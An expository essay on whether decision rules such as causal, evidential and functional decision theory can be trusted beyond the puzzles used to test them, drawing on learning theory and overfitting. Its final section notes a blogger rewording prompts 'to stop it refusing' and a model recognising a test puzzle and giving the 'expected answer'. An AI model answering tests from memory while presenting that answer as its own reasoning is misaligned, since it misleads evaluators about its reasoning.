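# Whether a decision rule that gets test cases right can be trusted on other decision problems

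## Decision rules and the puzzles used to test them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. Economists and statisticians use it as a tool, while philosophers mostly argue about its foundations, especially about which general rule picks out the rational act. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have conducted much of that argument through puzzles. Each puzzle is a short invented story, usually with two available acts, on which the candidate rules disagree. A rule gains credit when it gives the answer people think is right and loses credit when it doesn't.

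Only a few puzzles are commonly used to test decision rules, but the rules are supposed to govern an unlimited range of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, decision theory should address every possible decision problem, realistic or not. This raises the question of how much a rule's success on a few puzzles shows about how it would do on the rest.

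### Problems, rules and verdicts

A decision problem consists of the acts open to the agent, the possible states of the world, the agent's probabilities, and the value of each outcome, where an outcome is what results from a given act in a given state. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who can study for an exam or not, and who will either pass or fail. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. She values passing at 1 after a dull week of study and 5 after a week of fun, and failing at −8 and −2 respectively.

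A decision rule is a function that takes any decision problem and returns the act or acts it permits. The familiar kind calculates each act's expected utility by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, then permits the act or acts with the highest total. For a student deciding whether to study, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

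A decision rule can meet the definition without being sensible. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) mentions a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which is a valid function but a terrible way to make decisions. Theorists usually use test cases to tell good rules from bad ones. They describe a decision problem, work out which act the rule returns, and compare that answer with the accepted verdict, the judgement that a particular act is the right one in that problem.

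Causal decision theory began in a letter that Stalnaker wrote in May 1972, *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He reported that he had just discovered Newcomb's problem (set out below) and that his intuitive reaction was that only one choice in it is rational. The usual principle of maximising expected utility seemed to favour the other choice, so he proposed a new formula for expected utility and observed that the rational choice follows from it. He then tried the formula on a second case, a man wondering whether to smoke, and found its answer clearly right there too. Newcomb's problem could hardly have been a counterexample to the new formula, since Stalnaker had proposed the formula to get that problem right.

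Theorists still test decision rules against puzzles. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, observes that most of the debate between the two oldest rival theories has been about whether each can get the "right verdict" in various scenarios. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer puzzles on which intuitions agree, because they regard those intuitions as better data for choosing between theories. *Decision Theories*, a primer on the discussion forum Less Wrong, lists requirements for a better theory. Several are answers to puzzles, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem and getting every one-player game right. The last is that the theory should be reasonably simple, without "a bunch of ad-hoc rules". The author evidently saw that a rule assembled case by case could meet the other requirements and still not be worth adopting.

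### Three rules in one notation

Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all tell the agent to maximise expected utility. They differ over which probabilities go into the sum. Let *a* be an act, *x* whatever the agent has observed before choosing, *o* a possible outcome, u(o) the value of that outcome, and P the agent's probabilities. The sign Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes". Each rule gives every available act a score and picks the act with the highest:

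- EDT: score(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · u(o)
- CDT: score(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) · u(o)
- FDT: score(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · u(o)

These formulas are from Yudkowsky and Soares, with the notation made uniform. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a closely related set.

In EDT, P(o | a, x) is the probability of outcome *o* given that the agent performs *a* and has observed *x*. She treats her own act as evidence about the world. The act with the highest score is the one she would be happiest to learn she was about to perform.

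The *do* in CDT comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and stands for an intervention. The agent imagines that her act is set to *a* from outside, cut off from whatever would normally have produced it, and that only the effects of the act change. For example, a storm is likely given a low barometer reading, but forcing the needle down with a finger does not cause a storm. EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act, as with the low reading, while CDT uses probabilities under an intervention, as with the forced needle.

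FDT also uses an intervention, but on the output of the agent's decision function, F. This function is the procedure that turns her beliefs and aims into a choice, and F(x) is its output when she has observed *x*. She imagines that output being *a* and lets everything that depends on it change too, including her own bodily act, the behaviour of anyone else who runs the same procedure, and the expectations of anyone who has modelled it accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

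In the formulas for EDT and CDT, the agent updates her probabilities on *x* before comparing acts, whereas in the formula for FDT she does not update them, and *x* only determines which output of the function she is choosing. This difference will matter in the last of the four puzzles.

The rules also need information that the four parts of a decision problem don't supply. For CDT, the theorist must add a map of what causes what. For FDT, the map must also show what depends on the output of the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive such a map from observation and experiment.

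All three formulas give an act the same score when the act is connected with the rest of the world only through its effects, as in the student's exam and most everyday choices. The rules can give different scores only in Newcomb-like problems, where an act is evidence about things it doesn't cause. Test cases meant to distinguish the rules therefore have to be Newcomb-like, which makes the standard ones a very unusual sample of the decisions people face.

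### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in B if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only B. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of B are fixed and the predictor has left.

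| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars measure value. Under EDT the agent asks what each act would indicate about box B. If she one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99; if she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01. So:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

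EDT therefore picks one-boxing by a very wide margin.

Under CDT the agent's act cannot alter what the predictor did earlier, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing scores p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing scores p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, because the lower figure in each column of the table of outcomes is $1,000 larger than the upper one. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

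FDT gives the same two figures as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, but calculates them differently. Because the predictor has modelled the agent's decision function, when she imagines that function returning "one-box", she also imagines the prediction and the probable contents of the box changing to match. She does not believe that her act sends a signal back in time.

The predictor doesn't have to be 99% accurate for the puzzle to work. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) worked out how reliable it must be for the conflict to arise. If *q* is the predictor's average accuracy over the two acts and *r* is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, EDT favours one-boxing whenever *q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/2. Here *r* is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, so the fact that nobody can read minds is not a good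 reason to dismiss the puzzle.

Philosophers have disputed which choice is right for more than fifty years without reaching agreement.

### Three companions

The smoking lesion puzzle assumes the truth of a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, that smoking and cancer go together because they share a cause. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the calculations for EDT and CDT are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and refraining in place of one-boxing. EDT therefore picks refraining, since smoking would be strong evidence of cancer, and CDT picks smoking,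 since smoking does no damage. FDT also picks smoking, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and stays as it is whatever the decision function returns. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which says that an agent with the lesion would notice her own craving. The craving would already give her any evidence that smoking could, so once she took it into account, EDT would let her smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this works, call the puzzle "badly confused", and keep it only for its historical importance. So even before anyone judges whether a rule's answer is right, what that answer is can depend on how a theorist fills in the story.

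In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They know that they reason alike, and neither can affect the other's choice. Under CDT the agent defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Under EDT she cooperates, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too. Under FDT she also cooperates, because the same decision function determines both choices. Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in place of the predictor, since cooperating means leaving the extra $1,000, and the agent gets the million if and only if her twin leaves it too. (Lewis would take the $1,000 in both problems.)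 If he is right, counting a rule's success on both puzzles may be counting the same success twice.

The transparent Newcomb problem lets the agent see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone *on seeing it full*. Without the last phrase, an agent resolved to take B alone only when it was empty would make every prediction false, and the predictor could not be reliable. Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes, because her choice gives no further evidence about their contents and taking both gives her $1,001,000, while taking B alone gives her $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think taking both is rational here, but FDT recommends taking B alone. An agent following FDT asks what her decision function should return when she sees a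 full box, and she scores each answer without first assuming that the box is full. If the function returns "one-box", the predictor probably fills the box, and the expected sum is $990,010. (The $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs, the box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000.) If it returns "two-box", the agent will most likely face an empty box, and the expected sum is $11,000.

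The answers to the four puzzles, with EDT's answer to the smoking lesion given as it stands before any tickle defence, are these:

| Puzzle | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | two-box | one-box |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | two-box | two-box | one-box |

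The table doesn't show which answers are correct, so each rule's score depends on the verdicts of the person scoring it. A theorist who would two-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, smoke and defect will give CDT four out of four and FDT one. Someone who would one-box in both versions, smoke and cooperate will give FDT four and CDT one.

### From right answers to a sound rule

Suppose that the verdicts are settled and that some rule matches all of them. Its supporters then want to conclude something about the rule itself. They seldom write the argument out, but it seems to run roughly as follows:

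1. The rule is right on these cases: its answer matches the accepted verdict in each, and the accepted verdicts are correct.
2. A rule would be unlikely to get all these cases right unless it picked acts for the right reasons.
3. So the rule probably picks acts for the right reasons.
4. A rule that picks acts for the right reasons will also be right on decision problems that nobody has tried it on.
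5. So the rule is sound.

In this argument, a reason is a feature of the decision situation that counts in favour of an act and explains why it is worth choosing. In the smoking lesion, one reason to smoke is that the agent would enjoy it and come to no harm by it. The argument is stronger with steps 2 and 3, which bring in reasons, than it would be if it generalised directly from tried cases to untried ones. That generalisation would need a representative sample of decision problems, and theorists chose these four puzzles precisely because they are unlike ordinary decisions. Some participants in the debate explicitly ask for reasons. Vassend, for example, holds that a complete theory should capture why some acts are more rational than others, and should reach its verdicts "in the right way".

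Another difficulty is that "sound" in step 5 could mean several things. The weakest is that the rule will give right answers on other problems, whether all of them, most of them, or only those of a certain kind. This is a prediction about the rule's output, and it leaves open why the answers are right.

A supporter may instead mean that the rule is the correct standard of rational choice, so that acts are rational *because* the rule permits them. That is a much stronger claim, and a single genuine counterexample would refute it. Even if the rule got every case right, that would not establish the claim. For example, the rule "do whatever a perfectly rational adviser would tell you to do" never gives a wrong answer, but it does not explain why any answer is right, since the adviser must have some other basis for the advice.

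The claim may instead be that the rule is safe to follow, which depends on the agent's own limits and the size of the possible losses. A rule that goes wrong once in a thousand decisions is dangerous if that one decision costs the agent everything she has, but a rule that always leaves her a dollar short of the best result does little harm, even though it is never strictly right. A rule may also be the correct standard without being usable. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that solving their equations for a realistic model of the world, with a variable for every belief, would be intractable.

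According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that two-boxing is the rational act in Newcomb's problem and still grant that a rational person, with time to prepare, would cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the predictor rewards people who have it. On that view, causal decision theory is the correct standard for the act, but an agent who is going to meet the predictor has good reason to become someone who won't follow it.

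## How many different rules pass the same tests

Step 2 of the supporter's argument was that a rule would be unlikely to get all the test cases right unless it picked acts for the right reasons. That depends on how many other rules would also get them right, and a toy example shows that many would.

Suppose there were only 20 decision problems, each with two acts, and a rule had to pick exactly one act in each. A rule would then be a list of 20 choices, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such lists. Suppose theorists test ten of the problems. A rule with a perfect record gives the accepted verdict on all ten but can pick either act in each of the other ten, so 2^10 = 1,024 rules have a perfect record. On every untested problem, 512 of them pick one act and 512 pick the other. One of the 1,024 is right on all ten untested problems, one is wrong on all ten, and 252 are right on exactly five.

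Each further test halves the number of rules that still fit, so after 20 tests only one would remain. But there is no limit to the number of real decision problems. Raising the prize in box A from $1,000 to $1,001 makes a new problem, and a rule can choose a different act in it. So infinitely many rules pass any finite set of tests but disagree on other problems.

Most of these rules are absurd, and a supporter of CDT or FDT can fairly reply that nobody would propose them. But they pass the same tests as the sensible rule, so the supporter needs a reason other than the test results to reject them.

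### A lookup table and a patched rule

Two such rules are easy to build. Suppose the accepted verdicts on the four standard puzzles are the ones FDT returns.

The lookup table stores those four problems with their answers. Given any other problem, it returns whichever act comes first in the alphabet.

The patched rule follows CDT with two exceptions. If someone has filled a box based on a guess about the agent's choice, the agent takes only that box. If the other player is her psychological twin, she cooperates.

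Both rules pass all four tests. They can also be tried on three more problems. The first is the student's exam. The second is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right only half the time, whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing then has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. The third is Newcomb's problem without the boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has paid $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account if and only if the predictor expected her to refuse a cheque for $1,000.

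| Problem | FDT | Lookup table | Patched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four standard puzzles | accepted verdicts | accepted verdicts | accepted verdicts |
| Student's exam | study | don't study | study |
| Newcomb, predictor right half the time | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Cheque and bank account | refuse | accept | accept |

The lookup table fails on an ordinary decision, so nobody would use it for long. The patched rule's flaws are harder to notice because it handles everyday choices as well as CDT does. It fails only when a story has boxes or a good predictor but not both, because its exceptions refer to incidental details of the puzzles. Anyone who thinks one-boxing is right presumably thinks so because of the connection between the choice and the prediction, and the patched rule ignores how strong that connection is.

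The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which conflict about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. To the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date, Goodman replied that speakers who had grown up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green". By the same reasoning, the patched rule looks patched only to people who lack a single word for what it does.

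Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stretch of conversation up to some fixed length. The machine could converse sensibly, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, since its programmers did all the thinking. His example goes further than Goodman's "grue", which leads to different predictions about new emeralds, because the machine need not make any mistake within its range. Similarly, a table with the right answers to all 20 problems in the toy world would make no errors there, but it would not pick any act for a reason. Even complete testing in that world would therefore not establish step 3 of the supporter's argument.

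### What ten correct answers could show

A record might still make it probable that a rule does well on new problems, and under ideal conditions the strength of that evidence can be worked out exactly. Suppose problems come up at random, with fixed probabilities, each independently of the others. A rule's error rate is the probability that it gets the next problem wrong. Fix one rule before drawing any problems, and let *p* be its error rate. It gets one problem right with probability 1 − p, and ten in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of a perfect record. To find the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, solve:

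(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A rule that errs more than about 26% of the time would get all ten test cases right less than once in 20 attempts. For a rule that gets all ten right, 26% is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row. With only the four standard puzzles, the bound is 53%.

These figures assume a single rule, chosen beforehand. If a theorist tries 100 rules and keeps one that gets all ten cases right, bad rules have had many more chances to pass by luck. If every rule decided by coin toss, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of the 100 would do so is about 9%.

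The bound has to allow for this. Let H be the set of candidates, |H| their number and *n* the number of problems. A rule with an error rate above ε gets all *n* problems right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is never more than e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the chance that any such bad rule gets a perfect record is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk one is willing to run, and taking logarithms gives:

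ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 100 candidates, ten problems and δ = 0.05, this is (4.61 + 3.00)/10, or about 76%. The exponential simplifies the algebra but overstates a bad rule's chance of passing when ε is large. Solving 100 × (1 − ε)^10 = 0.05 directly gives a tighter bound of 53%. The same ten correct answers are much weaker evidence when the theorist had 100 rules to choose from. If all 1,048,576 rules in the toy world are candidates, the formula gives 169%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

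Computer scientists call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct", where δ measures how probable the guarantee is and ε measures how approximate it is. Valiant introduced the idea in 1984, and Gilbert Harman brought it to other philosophers' attention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*.

In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) explain how to extend the reasoning to infinite sets of rules. They use "enumerative induction" to mean picking the rule in a set that makes the fewest errors on the data. They point out that if the set has no significant limits, this method allows every possible inference about new cases. The limit that matters is on the set's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A set of rules "shatters" a collection of cases if, for every way of labeling those cases, some rule in the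 set fits all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection that the set can shatter.

There are infinitely many rules of the form "take one box exactly when the predictor's accuracy is above *t*", one for each value of *t*. With the standard prizes, EDT behaves like the rule with *t* = 0.5005. These rules can fit either verdict on a single problem, but no value of *t* yields one-boxing against a 60% predictor and two-boxing against a 90% one, so the VC dimension of this set is only 1. The set of all decision rules can fit every combination of verdicts on any collection of problems. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that one can calculate in advance how much data enumerative induction needs if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Even then, the chosen rule is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the best rule in the set, which may be poor.

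### Puzzles are not a random sample

The bounds depend on random sampling, but decision theorists pick puzzles on which the rival rules disagree. Randomly sampling everyday choices wouldn't help them choose between the rules. If CDT, EDT and FDT each got 59 randomly drawn ordinary choices right, such as whether to study or which bus to catch, the upper bound on each rule's error rate would be just under 5%. The rules would still give conflicting answers to Newcomb's problem, because Newcomb-like problems are so rare that a rule can get every one of them wrong and still have a tiny error rate.

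One could define the error rate over Newcomb-like problems alone, but that requires assuming how often each kind comes up, and nobody has data on this. In their *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), Harman and Kulkarni defend the sampling assumption for practical tasks such as reading handwritten postcodes, where tomorrow's envelopes are much like today's. They add that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. That condition would not hold if a world without predictors became one full of them.

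Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*, give the example of a statistical rule that could predict lung cancer quite accurately from nicotine-stained clothes. If a government then made everyone wash their clothes, the rule would fail, because the policy would change the distribution the sample came from.

It is also doubtful that the test cases are independent. If Lewis was right that the twin prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form, the four standard puzzles are at most three separate tests, and the bound for a single rule rises from 53% to 63%. The number |H| in the bound should also include every formula a theorist would have discarded, including unpublished ones. Stalnaker, for example, did not fix his formula before the test. If it had favoured the other choice in Newcomb's problem, he would presumably have looked for a different one, and nobody knows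 how many he would have been willing to try.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to make the problem worse. The version about learning from examples considers every possible set of correct answers and gives each the same weight. Averaged over all of them, every method of choosing a rule has the same error on cases outside the data.

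In the toy world, the correct verdicts on the ten untested problems could form any of 1,024 patterns. Whatever a rule picks in a given problem, half of the patterns make that pick right, so every rule averages five out of ten across all the patterns. This is true however the theorist chose the rule, so a rule chosen because it failed all ten tests would do as well on average on the untested problems as one chosen because it passed them all.

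This is consistent with the 26% bound, which limits how often a bad rule gets a perfect record. If all patterns of verdicts are equally likely, a perfect record is rare, and a rule that gets one by luck is still as likely to be wrong as right on each remaining case. The "95%" in the bound is therefore not the probability that a rule with a perfect record is good. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about how likely good rules were before the test.

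The theorems show that a rule's record supports conclusions about untried problems only if we assume something about how problems resemble one another, and that assumption can't come from the record itself. They don't show that all ways of choosing a rule are equally good in fact. They give every pattern of verdicts the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the verdict on one problem has no bearing on the verdict on any other. Few people who think about rational choice believe that. For example, if the connection between choice and prediction is a reason to one-box, it should also be a reason to refuse the cheque.

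### Simplicity and overfitting

A preference for simple hypotheses usually helps scientists choose among those that fit the same data. Timothy Williamson has argued that philosophers should learn from scientists, most fully in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2025). A draft chapter for that book, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), begins with curve-fitting. For any *n* measurements at different values of *x*, a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through every point exactly. Some of the measurements will be slightly wrong, and the curve passes through those too. It will almost certainly miss new measurements. A longer equation can fit the old and new points together, but it will tend to have more humps and dips and do no better on the next measurements. Scientists call this overfitting. They prefer a simpler curve that passes near the points, partly because a bad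 measurement then stands out as an outlier.

As Williamson reports, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this explains why scientists are right to prefer simple theories. They relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which gives an estimate of how well a family of curves will predict new data. The estimate is the logarithm of the probability that the family's best-fitting curve gives the old data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter never makes the best fit worse, but it raises the estimate only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. On this account, scientists can use simplicity as a guide to accurate prediction without assuming that the world itself is simple.

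Williamson sees the same fault in philosophy. Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. For decades afterwards, other philosophers added clauses to the definition, but new counterexamples followed. Williamson compares this to adding epicycles in ancient astronomy. A theorist could defend the patched rule indefinitely in the same way, by adding a clause about cheques, then one about predictors who toss coins.

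However, the history of definitions of knowledge is weaker evidence against patching than it looks. Williamson himself conjectures that there was no correct definition of the kind philosophers wanted. If so, a simpler definition would have failed too, so the repeated failures don't show that patching was the problem.

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, extends the worry to ethics, where philosophers revise their principles in response to increasingly elaborate trolley cases. Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of one book. One danger is that a principle with enough clauses will fit a mistaken verdict as easily as a correct one. Decision theorists run the same risk. If each of ten accepted verdicts has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong, in which case a rule that matches all ten reproduces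 the mistake.

Simplicity counts against the lookup table and the patched rule, but it does little to decide between CDT, EDT and FDT, since each can be stated in one line. Simplicity is also hard to measure. Williamson notes that a sine wave with three adjustable parameters can fit all sorts of data if its waves are close enough together, while an ordinary cubic equation has four parameters. The sine wave is simpler by that count, yet scientists would think it bizarre to prefer it without some reason to expect waves.

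A theorist may also be able to change a rule's verdict without changing its formula, by redrawing the map that FDT needs or altering the details of a story, such as the craving in the tickle defence. If the theorist can do this after seeing the verdict, the map or the story is an adjustable parameter. Harman and Kulkarni make a similar point about machine learning, where they call the choice of how to represent the cases "much more an art than a science".

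*What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new cases well. A perfect fit is therefore not a fault in itself, even when some of the data are wrong. A rule's quality depends on how it behaves between and beyond the cases it fits, and nobody has written down the rule that a language model follows when it is used as a decision procedure.

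Even when preferring simpler rules improves prediction, it may not lead to the correct standard of rational choice. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson stress that methods for predicting well can favour a hypothesis known to be false. Vapnik advised often fitting a polynomial of lower degree than the true one when data are scarce, because the simpler curve will make smaller errors. A decision rule chosen this way might usually give right answers without explaining why any of them is right.

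Someone who only wants the right answer to the next problem may not need a general rule. Harman's *Moral particularism and transduction* draws on results in statistical learning theory to argue that inferring directly from old cases to a new one can be more effective than generalising first. Judging the cheque problem by its similarity to Newcomb's problem would be an inference of this kind. It could be reasonable without helping us choose between EDT and FDT.

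### Hard tests and held-out cases

Defenders of testing by cases have a good reply to the complaint about sampling, which is that a deliberately chosen test can provide far more evidence than a random one. Passing a test supports a rule more strongly the more likely its rivals were to fail. If a sound rule is certain to pass and an unsound rival has a one-in-ten chance, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the sound rule by ten. The student's exam problem, and a thousand more like it, would leave the odds between CDT, EDT and FDT unchanged because all three recommend studying.

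Hard tests are also efficient when the list of candidates is short. Suppose that one-boxing and smoking are the correct verdicts, and that the only candidates are CDT, EDT without the tickle defence, and FDT. Newcomb's problem eliminates CDT and the smoking lesion eliminates EDT, so two cases leave only FDT, which thousands of random cases might not do. But the list is incomplete, and the same two cases don't eliminate the lookup table, the patched rule, or serious rules that nobody has yet thought of. Results on puzzles that theorists chose to separate three rules are good evidence about which of the three is best, but much weaker evidence that the best one is sound.

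Held-out cases address a different weakness, the theorist's freedom to fit the rule to the verdicts. This freedom matters because a theorist who would have kept adjusting the formula until it matched the verdicts was bound to get a match eventually, whether or not the final formula was sound. Some philosophers deny that it matters. They may argue that whether a formula returns one-boxing doesn't depend on whether its inventor knew the verdict beforehand. That is true, but the order of events is still evidence about how the theorist selected the formula. Powers quotes Christopher Hitchcock and Sober to similar effect, saying that the more easily a theory can accommodate new data, the less its fit with those data counts in its favor.

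Holding back some test cases can give a lower upper bound on a rule's error rate. Suppose a theorist has 20 randomly drawn problems and 100 candidate rules. If the theorist uses all 20 problems to choose a rule and it gets them all right, the upper bound on its error rate, solved directly, is 32%. If the theorist uses ten to choose a rule and it then gets the other ten right, the upper bound is 26%. The second bound is lower because only the chosen rule is tested on the held-back problems, so the number of rules tried earlier doesn't affect it.

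*Biting Bullets*, a post on the grecowansley newsletter, lists this kind of split among the standard statistical guards against overfitting. Powers doubts that it transfers easily to ethics. Ethicists may not have enough reliable verdicts to set some aside, and it isn't clear which they should hold back. Nobody can check whether it was right to divert a trolley as easily as a forecaster can check for clouds by looking at the sky. Both doubts apply to decision theory, where any competent theorist already knows the standard puzzles and cannot forget them while designing a rule.

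In practice, a rule can instead be tested on new puzzles that weren't used to devise it. Stalnaker's second case, about a man deciding whether to smoke, is closer to such a test than Newcomb's problem, because Stalnaker already had his formula when he tried it on the smoking case. But he chose the case himself, and one success is weak evidence. Even if the problem had been drawn at random, one correct answer would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rule's error rate is at most 95%.

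Tests by opponents are better, and so are systematic variations on old puzzles. Replacing the boxes in Newcomb's problem with a cheque exposes a rule that responds to irrelevant details, and lowering the predictor's accuracy exposes one that ignores how strongly the choice and the prediction are connected. For such a test to count as held out, the theorist must settle the map and the details of the story before working out the rule's answer, and judges should reach their verdict without knowing that answer. A theorist who repairs the rule after it fails needs fresh cases to test the new version, because the old ones influenced its design.

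## Using a language model as the decision procedure

CDT and the patched rule each fit in a few lines, so anyone can work out what they recommend in a new problem. Other decision procedures have no such summary. L Rudolf L proposed one in *VDT*, a post on Less Wrong from 1 April 2025. VDT, short for "vibe decision theory", tells the agent to take the act with the best vibes. The agent describes her situation and options to a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to write replies, and asks it which act has the best vibes. L Rudolf L used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

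### A perfect score on nine puzzles

The post tries the procedure on nine puzzles. Four are Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, and the prisoner's dilemma played once and played repeatedly. The other five are:

- **Parfit's hitchhiker.** A mind-reading driver will rescue the agent from a desert only if the driver predicts that she will pay $100 once she is home.
- **Counterfactual mugging.** A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the $100.
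- **Logical counterfactual mugging.** A digit of pi takes the place of the coin.
- **The Bomb.** One box contains a bomb and the other costs $100 to take. The predictor has left a note saying that it expected the agent to pay the $100 and so put the bomb in the other box.
- **Commitment races.** Agents hurry to commit themselves to threats before anyone else does.

L Rudolf L faults each established rule on at least one problem in this list. CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, EDT refuses to smoke, and FDT takes the box with the bomb in it. According to the post, the language model Claude gives "the reasonable answer in all dilemmas".

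The post was an April Fools' joke, as someone confirmed in reply to a puzzled reader. But it ends with a passage in which Isaiah Berlin rejects the belief in a single principle to govern our lives, and some commenters took the point seriously. One argued that asking Claude is a well-defined decision theory, and asked what the more elegant theories are for if this one fits our intuitions better.

Others replied that people want a formal theory because they suspect their intuitions are sometimes wrong, and a procedure that reproduces those intuitions can't correct them. One commenter thought the more important aim of decision theory was to work out why we should do one thing rather than another. Asking Claude doesn't help with that unless there is evidence that its standards for a good reason match ours.

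Commenters also disputed the marking, and two of them would have given Claude less than nine out of nine. One agreed with all of FDT's answers and was surprised that Claude declined to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Another did not think cooperating unconditionally was right in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the perfect score is weak evidence

L Rudolf L admits to "a bit of prompt engineering to stop it refusing or being silly", so some of the answers came only after the request was reworded. Each wording is in effect a different candidate rule, which makes the perfect score less impressive. L Rudolf L does not say in the post how many wordings were used.

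The puzzles were also very probably in the model's training data. Newcomb's problem is famous, and Less Wrong users have discussed most of the others at length. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, an informal test of other models, noted that those models' answers agreed with the prevailing view on Less Wrong, as one would expect if they were trained on its pages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, contains a clear example of recognition. The question was a version of XOR blackmail, in which an agent receives a letter demanding $100 million. A perfect predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal that will cost her $150 million is coming, or she will pay on receiving the letter. Mythos 5 worked out that EDT recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that there is no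 scandal, and that CDT and FDT recommend refusing. It then identified the puzzle as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, noted that they favour refusing, wrote that the "expected answer" was no, and answered no. Its reasoning and its memory of the paper both supported refusing, so the answer alone can't show which of them produced it.

A language model can answer a standard puzzle from memory. Human theorists also know these puzzles, but once they have written down a formula, their memory doesn't affect its output.

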